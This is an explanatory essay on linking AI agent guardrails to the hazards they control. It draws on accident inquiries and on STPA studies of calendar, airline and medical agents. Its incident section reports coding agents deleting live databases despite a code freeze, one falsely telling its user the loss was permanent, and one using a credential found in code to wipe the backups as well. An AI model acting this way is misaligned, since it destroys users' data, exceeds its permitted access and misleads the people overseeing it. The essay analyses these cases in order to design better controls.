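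Participants at the workshop behind *Grand Challenges of Traceability* made a similar comparison. When a programmer links a code change to an entry in the bug tracker, the entry closes and the programmer benefits immediately, whereas trace links may bring no benefit until the project reaches certification. *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (2022), based on a literature review and a survey of practitioners, examines links from a requirement back to its origin, the kind that would explain an inherited guardrail. It concludes that their benefits depend strongly on the people, their tasks and the project. A team with high turnover gains far more from such links than a solo developer who remembers every incident.

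One remedy is to require traceability. Some teachers at the workshop discussed deducting marks from students whose code did not trace back to a feature. A company could refuse to merge a guardrail that has no hazard number, although an engineer in a hurry could satisfy the rule by entering an arbitrary one.

It is probably better to give engineers something in return for recording a guardrail's reason. In the same collection, Vierhauser and colleagues propose linking runtime violations to the requirements and design documents behind them. For an agent, the message reporting a blocked action could include the guardrail's recorded reason. The engineer called at night when the agent stops working, often the one who wrote the guardrail, would then have a use for the link. People would also read the reasons, and so notice wrong ones sooner.

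The workshop participants also discussed appointing one or two people to make the links afterwards. This spares the other developers the work, but the people appointed have to reconstruct reasons they never knew, and the participants expected that finding and fixing missing links would take a lot of effort.

### Recovering links from text

Researchers have tried since the 1990s to have software do this reconstruction. The early methods compare words. A program treats each text as a list of words and scores how much two lists overlap. When no word repeats within a text, a common score is

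similarity = number of shared words / √(words in the first text × words in the second).

The hazard "agent refunds wrong account" and the function description "check refund account matches payer" share two words if the program treats "refunds" and "refund" as the same word, so their score is 2/√(4 × 5), or about 0.45. The hazard "agent discards uncommitted work" and the guard description "block git reset hard" share no words and score zero, even though the guard exists to prevent that hazard.

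Later methods try to close this gap. Some learn from a collection of documents which words tend to occur together, and others represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. A language model can go further, because its training data probably includes many explanations of what `git reset --hard` does. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) describes a recent system, LiSSA, that first searches for the pieces of code closest in meaning to a requirement, then asks a language model whether each one is related. Methods that only prompt a language model suit agent projects that have never recorded any links, because, unlike most other machine learning methods, they don't need correct links from the same project to learn from.

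Such a tool is measured by its precision, the share of its proposed links that are correct, and its recall, the share of the correct links that it proposes. High precision is hard to achieve because almost all possible links are wrong. The medical-records program iTrust, one of Hey and Frattini's two test projects, has 131 requirements and 226 code files, which make 29,606 possible pairs. Only 286 of these, just under 1%, are real links. A tool that wrongly accepted 2% of the unrelated pairs would propose 586 false links. Even if it also found every real link, only about a third of its proposals would be correct.

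### How the wording of requirements affects recovery

Hey and Frattini looked for 28 types of quality defect in 189 descriptions of what iTrust and a tourism program, eTour, should do. They then ran five recovery tools on the descriptions and tested which defects affected the results. Some made the results worse, such as sentences that don't begin with a noun phrase. For example, an instruction in eTour to "activate the feature" doesn't say who acts. Other defects improved the results, such as implementation details, which textbooks advise leaving out of requirements. These details presumably bring the wording closer to that of the code. The defects also affected each tool differently, so the best tool for one project may not be the best for another.

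Anyone listing hazards therefore faces a trade-off between coverage and ease of matching. A program can easily match "The agent runs `git reset --hard`" to the reset guard, but that wording describes only one way the harm can happen. "The agent discards uncommitted work" covers every way but is harder to match. A team can keep the broad version, which is the better hazard, and list known examples under it for the program to match.

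The two test projects total about 27,000 lines of code, which is larger than a toy example but may not represent industrial software. Results for requirements and code may also not carry over to hazards and guardrails. A recovery tool can only match texts that exist, and hardly any of the instructions in Chakrabarti's study had a recorded reason. If nobody wrote down the incident behind a guardrail, a language model can only guess at it.

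### Checking the proposed links

Suppose a team has 50 hazards and 40 guardrails, and 60 of the 2,000 possible pairs are real links. A tool proposes 80 links, of which 48 are correct, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 80%. If a person needs three minutes to check each proposal, checking all 80 takes four hours and should remove the 32 false links. To look for the 12 real links that the tool missed, the person would have to check the other 1,920 pairs, which would take another 96 hours.

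Nobody will do that, so the team has to decide which errors to accept. A missed link may make a useful guardrail look orphaned, and someone then has to investigate it. A false link can prevent an investigation that is needed. Suppose the tool links the old keyword list to the hazard "the agent reveals another customer's data" because both mention customers. The list then no longer appears in the search for orphans, and if the hazard has no other control, the hazard no longer appears in the search for uncovered hazards. It therefore makes sense to set the tool strictly for guardrails and accept more missed links.

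Human checking is also less reliable than this calculation assumes. Chitre, Hayes and colleagues, also writing in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, recall an earlier experiment in which analysts unexpectedly failed to improve the links that a program had proposed. They planned to repeat the experiment with students to see how the quality of the initial list and the time spent on it affect the final result.

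Switching a guardrail off is a better way to check its proposed link to a hazard than reading. If an attempt to send a refund to the wrong account succeeds only when the account check is off, the link is real. If switching the check off changes nothing, a person should review the link. The team has to write an attempt like this for each hazard, but can keep it as a test.

This check also works for a trained classifier. Comparing texts helps little there because the classifier's behaviour isn't written in code. Borg, Englund and Durán, who work on self-driving cars, asked in 2017 where a trace link should end when a neural network implements a safety requirement. They suggested a protective "safety cage" around the network, a version of the network that people can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it. For the refund agent's injection classifier, the test examples are the easiest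 to record.

A link-recovery tool probably takes the least effort to use when an engineer is adding a guardrail. *Traceability in the Wild* trained a program on six open-source projects to fill in missing links between code changes and bug-tracker entries. A similar program could read a new guardrail, suggest the three most likely hazards and prompt the engineer to choose one or write another. Answering takes a few seconds, and the engineer still knows why they added the guardrail.

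## Accidents in which hazards and controls came apart

Rempel's audits counted missing links, but they could not show whether any of the gaps led to harm. Accident inquiries sometimes can, because investigators work out what each control was for and how it failed. The main cases are these:

| Case | Hazard | Control | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | A number too large for its storage shuts down the guidance units | A safety margin that held for Ariane 4 | The new rocket flew a different path |
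| Therac-25, 1985–87 | A radiation machine gives a patient a massive overdose | Software checks in place of hardware interlocks | The first safety analysis left out the software |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | A faulty sensor reading causes the flight software to push the nose down | Pilots notice and correct it | Boeing made the function stronger after assessing it |
| Nimrod, 2006 | Leaking fuel touches a hot pipe | Undecided in the safety case | The hazard was on the list, but nobody had properly assessed it |
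| Replit, 2025 | A coding agent deletes live data | An instruction to the agent | Nothing enforced the instruction |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A coding agent deletes live data | Backups | The agent could delete the backups too |

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4.

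The rocket had two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve. Before launch, each unit works out which way is down and which way is north. This alignment is meaningless once the rocket moves, but on Ariane 4 the calculation kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If someone halted the countdown in its last seconds, the launch crew could restart it without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The calculation was therefore still running after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reconstructed what happened next:

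1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number in the alignment calculation that depended on this speed grew far larger than expected.
2. The software tried to convert the number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, and this caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The reserve unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same software, followed less than a tenth of a second later.
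4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable whose conversion failed, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The source code did not mention this reasoning, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find it in the large volume of other documentation.

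A search for orphaned functions would not have flagged the alignment function, because it traced to a real requirement. Someone had to ask whether that requirement still applied. The inquiry even praised the programme for the "completeness and traceability of documents". Linking the unprotected variable to the assumption about Ariane 4's path might have helped, but a script that flags links after a change could still have missed the problem. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the guidance unit's specification, so there was no new path in it to compare with the old one.

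A realistic test would have been more reliable. When investigators simulated the flight using its actual path, the guidance units failed in the same way. The project had planned to include the units in its full simulations but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because engineers considered them already fully qualified.

The shutdown rule was itself a control. It was meant for random hardware faults, where switching to a reserve unit makes sense, but it responded to a design error by switching off two healthy units. A trace table would have correctly linked the rule to hardware faults without showing that it made another hazard worse. ISO 14971 requires a check for new hazards that a control creates, which is a better way to find this problem. A guardrail that stops an agent after any error needs the same check.

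The inquiry recommended that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed. This is compatible with keeping an unexplained guardrail until somebody has investigated it, because the reason for the alignment function was on record and no longer applied. The function protected a launch schedule, not the rocket. An agent's guardrail is also a good candidate for removal if its recorded reason no longer applies. The inquiry also wanted outside reviewers to consider "the substance of arguments" rather than check that verifications had taken place.

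### Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses from a computer-controlled radiation machine between June 1985 and January 1987. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much more intense electron beam at a piece of metal, so one hazard was this beam reaching the patient directly. Earlier models used software mainly to make operation more convenient, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. For the Therac-25, the designers removed many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous state, and relied on software for the safety checks. Yet the first safety analysis did not cover the software, according to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*. When problems began, investigators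 examined only the hardware because they assumed it was at fault.

A trace check would have been most likely to help here. An engineer who wanted to remove an interlock would have looked up its hazard and seen that an overdose was still possible. The hazard would then have needed a new control and a test of that control. With an analysis that covered only hardware, the entry for that test would have been empty or irrelevant.

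The team could still have filled in the entry badly. Someone who trusted the software might have written "software checks the beam" and linked it to a test under normal conditions, and the table would have looked complete. To test the replacement properly, the team would have had to recreate what the old interlock guarded against, for example by calling for the intense beam with the metal out of place.

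Interlocks can also make software look safer than it is. If the software calls for a dangerous beam and an interlock stops it, nobody gets hurt, and the software seems to have a good record. A developer might similarly remove a permission check because the agent has never caused damage. Before doing so, the developer should look at how often the check has refused an action. If it has refused 20 deletions in a month, the check may be what prevented damage, rather than the model.

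After the accidents, the manufacturer added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The manufacturer's later safety analysis called for ten hardware changes, the most important of which were interlocks, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*.

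Controls can also lose their independence over time. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. An agent's sandbox has the same weakness if the agent can edit the sandbox's settings. The trace table would still show the sandbox as a separate control, so the team should record each control's purpose and who or what can change it.

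### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. Investigators suspected that a flight-control function called MCAS had pushed each plane's nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor.

Boeing had added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail. At first it worked only at high speed, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019). During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably when close to a stall. The new limit was 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian investigation, as quoted by AirInsight.

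The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of an international team that the FAA convened, compared the safety analysis with the versions of the software requirements:

| Version of the requirements | What changed | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | MCAS worked at high speed only | Boeing analysed its failures |
| Revision D | Boeing added low speeds during flight tests | The team found none on record |
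| Revision E | The FAA certified the aircraft with this version | The team found none on record |

The severity rating did not reflect the change either. Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", the middle of aviation's five severity ratings. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that, because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examine what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly.

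The main control was the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would take one second to notice a malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement before they intervened was

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought they could easily correct. At that rate, the original limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped the movement after 2.2 seconds, before the pilots had to do anything. The new limit allowed it to continue for more than nine seconds. Raising the limit therefore made the aircraft more dependent on fast pilots, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. It cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

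Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would undo the movement each time. The crews in the two accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

This is the clearest example of a stale link. The safety analysis covered Revision C, but the aircraft had Revision E, and a very simple script could have flagged the mismatch. But the flag might not have changed anything. Boeing's engineers saw no need to update the analysis when they added low speeds, because they had decided that high speed was the critical case, and they could have closed the flag for the same reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers have a safety group independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design. Such a group would be a better judge of whether to close a flag.

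The documentation also made the change hard to see. Boeing kept its assumptions, including those about pilots, in separate documents from the requirements, and had no obvious process for checking that the assumptions remained valid. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents. According to a government audit reported by AIN (2020), FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase in MCAS's power, but key certification engineers said they didn't. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) mentions a document explaining how Boeing's hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and individual systems fit together. Boeing created it after a meeting in September 2019, six months after the second crash.

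The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the US transport department, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. An agent developer could easily make a similar mistake by assessing a refund tool with a $50 limit and later raising the limit to $500 without reassessing it. The trace link should therefore record the limit the assessment assumed, so that changing the limit reopens the assessment. Someone other than the person who raised the limit should then decide whether the assessment still holds.

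### Nimrod

A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe. The pipe carried hot air between engines so the crew could restart them in flight. It ran close to fuel pipes, according to a briefing from the Society of Petroleum Engineers.

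The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a defence ministry team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ in an independent role. Haddon-Cave (2009) examined it for the government in *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case listed the fire hazard as H73, but BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", according to extracts from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Of all the hazards listed, 40% were open and 30% were unclassified.

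A trace check would have found H73 immediately, because a search for open hazards would have returned it with the rest of the 40% that were open. The failure was that people accepted the safety case with those hazards still open. According to the London Review of Books, the officer who signed it off had not checked it carefully. The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, and many people assumed it was safe. Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case became essentially a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise.

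One remedy is to forbid use of the system while any hazard that could kill people remains open. For an agent, the equivalent would be to withhold the payment tool until someone has assessed the hazards of payments. But this rule gives staff a reason to close hazards without doing the work, and even the closed entries in the Nimrod safety case were unreliable, as the review found errors of fact, analysis and risk rating throughout. Somebody therefore has to check a few closed entries against the real system, which for the Nimrod would have meant looking at the pipe.

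The London Review of Books describes similar faults in the food-safety plan of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak. The plan claimed physically impossible cooling speeds and left out the bought-in products that caused the outbreak. Inspectors missed these problems too. A reviewer who only checks that every heading has an entry is likely to miss both kinds of mistake.

### Agents that deleted data

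In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database while he was using the agent to build an app. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a report in the AI Incident Database. Another instruction, quoted by SFist (2025), was "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

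These instructions were the control, and the agent could still carry out the action they prohibited. A trace table might have hidden this. If Lemkin had written "agent changes live data" in one column and "code freeze instruction" in the next, the hazard would have counted as covered. A test in which the agent obeyed the instruction would have completed the row, although the agent might disobey the next time. The table would have helped only if it distinguished instructions from enforced controls and Lemkin had a rule that an instruction is never enough to prevent an action that destroys data.

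Replit had a second control, a rollback feature, but Lemkin didn't know about it. The agent claimed that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described the feature, which also restores databases. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. A link from the hazard to the rollback feature would have been valuable because Lemkin could have read it without relying on the agent. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollback among the company's fixes. Separate databases protect the live data even if the agent ignores the freeze, provided the agent has no access to the live database.

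In April 2026, an agent deleted three months of customer data at the startup PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found a credential in the company's code and used it to delete the database, and that the backups were lost too. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and the model, among others, while many people online blamed Crane.

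Backups are the usual control against data loss, and a table could link them to that hazard and show a passing test. The normal test restores some data from a backup, so it would pass even if a single credential could delete both the data and the backup. A better test would run in a copy of the system, try to delete a backup with every credential the agent can reach, and fail if any attempt succeeded. To write that test, the team has to look for credentials the agent can find as well as those it was given.

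Another case, from September 2026, shows how a check can be linked to the right hazard and still be too narrow. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to a different place on the disk. If a guardrail restricts deletions to a project folder but checks only the path as written, it will allow a deletion that passes through a junction to files elsewhere. Only a test with a junction in the folder would catch this.

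### Limits of accident evidence

These cases were all chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often broken links lead to accidents. Suppose 90% of projects that have a serious accident contain a stale link, but so do 80% of projects that never have one. Finding a stale link would then multiply the odds of an accident by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If just 30% of the accident-free projects had a stale link, the factor would be 3. Accident reports can help estimate the percentage for projects with accidents, but not for those without. Rempel's audits suggest that the latter is high, at least for gaps in general.

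Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI. The collection has the same problem on a larger scale, because it doesn't include the number of agents that did similar work safely. Without that number, nobody can calculate a rate of damage or tell which missing controls matter most.

Hindsight also makes the broken links look more obvious than they were. The Joint Authorities Technical Review knew to look at MCAS, whereas Boeing's engineers had a whole aircraft to assess. The Ariane inquiry acknowledged that reviewers on such a large project face thousands of problems and that this type of design error is hard to spot. A script might have flagged Revision C, but perhaps along with hundreds of harmless mismatches. A trace check would therefore only have put the error on a list, and whether anyone would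 have acted on it depends on how long the list was and who read it.

Evidence from accidents is also biased against traceability, because when an engineer finds a stale link and repairs the control in time, there is no accident and usually no public report. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Nobody can count how many crashes tracing may have prevented.

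The accidents may not be typical either. Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors contributed to its accidents, whereas most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as an omission or a situation that nobody planned for. Tracing would probably help less with those, because it can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. The evidence on the Therac-25 is also incomplete because no official body ever investigated the accidents, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*.

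Records of agent incidents are much worse than those from the Ariane inquiry, whose investigators recovered the guidance units and read their memory. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Replit recovered the data. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) wrongly names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor. Much of what the public knows about both database deletions comes from the affected founders, who had an interest in who was blamed.

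Agent developers could gather better evidence from their own near misses. Whenever a trace check finds a stale link, the team could record the finding and replay the hazard in a copy of the system with the unrepaired control. If the agent does something harmful, the check has prevented a possible accident, and if it doesn't, the record still helps show how many flags are false alarms.

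## Deriving agent guardrails from a hazard analysis

Teams use hazard analysis to look for hazards before anyone uses the system, rather than waiting to learn of them one at a time from accidents and near misses. Several research groups have applied one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to agents and other AI systems. STPA works from possible losses towards requirements, so a team that writes down each step gets many of its trace links as a by-product.

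### The steps of STPA

Older methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis, examine how each part of a system could break. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that these methods suit hardware, whose parts fail at random, whereas software fails because of its design. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. For example, Ariane 5's guidance units shut down as their specification required.

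A small agent is enough to show the method. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts whenever its user edits the calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` reads all events, `update_event` changes one, and `send_email` writes to an address. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, summarise the four steps in the STPA handbook, which would apply to this agent as follows:

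1. List the losses and hazards. The user could lose privacy, and a colleague could lose an hour waiting for a meeting that has moved. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get. The user instructs the agent, the agent acts on the calendar and the email system, and the tools report back.
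3. Find the unsafe control actions by asking, for every action in the drawing, about four ways in which it could cause a hazard.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The agent might mention a private event because it thinks an explanation is polite, or because an outsider planted a request in an invitation.

Applied to `send_email`, the third step gives entries like these:

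| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not take it | It moves a meeting and tells nobody |
| The agent takes it and causes a hazard | The email contains private details |
| Wrong time or order | The email goes out before the calendar has accepted the change |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent emails two of the five attendees |

The lists grow quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. This is the main reason researchers want language models to do some of the analysis.

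### Following a leaked appointment

In Doshi and colleagues' example, the user adds an "STD treatment appointment" from noon to 1 p.m. the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., the user agrees, and the agent reveals the appointment in its email to coworkers. This happens without an attacker or a tool failure. The agent did resolve the conflict and notify people, but Khlaaf warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended.

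Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA that goes from losses straight to the behaviour that could cause them. For the leak, the chain is:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder and value | The user values privacy |
| Loss | Private information leaks |
| Hazardous behaviour | The agent includes private information in an email |
| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user explicitly authorises it |
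| Specification | An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, information derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
| Enforcement | A check outside the agent intercepts each `send_email` call and blocks private data |

The specification replaces a judgement about what is private with a rule that code can apply. Bob is not attending the appointment, so its title must be kept from him, but the title of the work meeting need not be. The clause on derived information also rules out vaguer sentences such as "she has to see a doctor".

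A second chain starts from the other attendees, who want to hear about changes in time. The requirement is that the agent promptly notifies them of every change, and the specification is that each `update_event` call must be directly followed by one email to every attendee. Code can check this specification, but it doesn't capture the whole requirement. An email with the wrong time would satisfy the specification. So would an email announcing a change that the calendar had rejected, because the specification doesn't require the call to have succeeded. The "wrong time or order" row of the full STPA checklist would probably have exposed the second problem. Someone therefore needs to review the link from a requirement to its specification as carefully as the link from the specification to the code.

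The enforcement layer sorts sequences of tool calls into four groups: forbidden, required, allowed without confirmation, and allowed only if the user confirms. For example, private data may not flow into an email, an email must follow each update, and the first email to each attendee needs no confirmation. The user decides only in doubtful cases, such as whether to include something private.

The two chains can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that forbids `send_email` after `list_events`. But the agent presumably has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so this policy would also block the notifications that the second specification requires. If both requirements are on record, a reviewer can notice the problem before users do. A more flexible option is to remove unrelated events from the model's context before it writes the email.

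A check that stops an agent from emailing private data needs a way to identify which data are private. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which offers only optional hints about this. Doshi and colleagues propose mandatory labels for what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. If the calendar labels a private appointment "public", the email still goes out, even when every step in the trace from hazard to guardrail is correct. The trace record should therefore include the source of the labels.

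### What the Alloy check established

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set size for one that breaks a rule. The model of the calendar agent contained the tools, the messages between them and the labels on each message. A condition called `private_leak` became true whenever private data reached a tool that should not receive it.

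Without the policies, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked data. With them, it found none, and it was still possible to create an event, reschedule it and email the participants without a leak. That last result matters because a policy that blocked everything would also prevent leaks.

The check shows that the rules prevent leaks in the model for sequences up to the size limit. It would miss a leak that needs more steps. Some limit is unavoidable because three tools allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of ten calls, even before accounting for what the messages contain. The check also assumes that the labels are correct and that a user's confirmation makes a flow safe, although users often confirm things they haven't read.

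The Alloy analysis used no language model, and the program that would intercept real tool calls was still future work. The Alloy result therefore belongs beside the specification in a trace table, as evidence that the rule is adequate. The control itself still needs a test, such as a script that reads the appointment and then tries to email its title to Bob.

### From 5,138 candidate requirements to 88

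Hong and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tried the approach on a larger scale. They reviewed agent benchmarks and ran two studies on rules for agents. One of the agents, from the MedAgentBench benchmark, looks up patient records and orders medication. It had no safety rules, so the researchers had to create some.

GPT-5.2 wrote the first 50 from a description of the agent's job and tools. An automated STPA tool running on GPT-5 then proposed 5,138 more, which the researchers reduced in five steps:

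| Step | Requirements left |
|---|---|
| Draw a random sample of 4% | 205 |
| Group similar ones and have a language model merge each group | 77 |
| Draw another random sample | 20 |
| Split compound requirements into single ones | 43 |
| Remove duplicates | 38 |

Together with the first 50, this made 88. The two samples kept 4% and then 26%, so only about 1% of the material from the hazard analysis remained. Sampling is reasonable in a study, where it keeps the set of rules manageable and avoids choosing them by hand, but a product team should not copy it. Suppose 50 of the 5,138 candidates describe the same fatal mistake, such as ordering a drug for the wrong patient. There is an 87% chance that the first sample includes at least one of them. If the model then merges them into a single requirement, that requirement has a 26% chance of entering the second sample, so the overall chance of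 getting through both samples is only about 23%. A product team should merge the candidates first, rank the results by severity and drop only the least serious.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) present the automated tool in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* and try it on an assistant that recommends hiking trails. For 20 groups of stakeholders, it produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which the researchers and a language model merged into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The tool found some useful hazards that the researchers had not expected, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions.

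Other entries described missing features as hazards. One was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", and the proposed control was a centralised dashboard, which makes the link circular. A team can prevent this by requiring each hazard to describe something that could go wrong for somebody, without mentioning the control.

### Which requirements code can enforce

Hong and colleagues then classified the requirements of three agents by hand, asking whether ordinary code could enforce each one.

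| Benchmark | Agent | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 88 medical requirements, 31 were out of scope. Some only gave information, some were requirements the model had invented for tools the agent didn't have, and others applied to the wider system, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently. A trace table should keep this last group and link them to controls outside the agent.

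Simple checks, such as comparing a ticket's owner with the customer who wants to cancel it, were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Only five needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information, the two kinds of rule that the calendar agent uses. The calendar agent may be unusual, or the people and models that wrote the benchmark rules may have covered tool calls one at a time and missed dangerous combinations.

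The remaining 26% concerned matters such as tone, made-up information, the order of questions in a conversation and common sense. Developers can sometimes rewrite such a requirement so that code can enforce it. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". The tools would then stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". The record should keep the original requirement beside the rewritten one, or a later maintainer may think the original also required that exact word.

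The 74% is a share of rules, and the share of risk may be very different. For the medical agent, the researchers left ten enforceable requirements out of their experiment because they lacked the medical knowledge these needed, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Those ten may matter more to a patient than many of the 23 they implemented.

### The effect on violations and task success

In the third study, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the checks. The prompt contained the full set of rules in both cases.

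| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every row. This was guaranteed, because the same checks both rejected and counted violations. The informative results are how often agents broke rules given in their prompts and how the checks affected task success.

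The violation rates may be somewhat too high because the researchers counted a run as a violation if the agent could not supply extra information that a check needed, such as the customer's identity. They did this even if the agent had acted for the right customer. They also could not classify 10% of GPT-5's airline runs.

Task success rose in every comparison. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but those on the airline benchmark, which had only 50 tasks, were not. Another version of the medical agent, which had two general tools for web requests instead of eight specific ones, completed 64% of tasks without checks, which is not significantly different from 67%. The checks therefore appear to have done no measurable harm to task success, and they sometimes helped. Judging by the logs, this is probably because an agent that runs into a check gets an error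 message with the reason and can try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result.

These studies test explicit requirements and symbolic guardrails, not traceability. None of them compares a team that had trace links with one that didn't, and a developer who wrote the same checks without recording any reasons would get the same results. The studies support traceability only indirectly, by showing that many requirements can have a simple control with a clear test. A trace record for these studies would also be incomplete, because the first 50 medical requirements came from a prompt, not a hazard analysis.

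### Binding principles to code

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, came closer to building a trace table. They wrote a tool that uses language models to perform STPA, then applied STPA to the tool itself. They derived 29 principles from the hazards they found, which included unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors. Twenty-one cover how the model should write an analysis; for example, it must not invent safety standards. The other eight govern the software around the model, which must, for example, log every call and hold back a report until automatic checks have passed.

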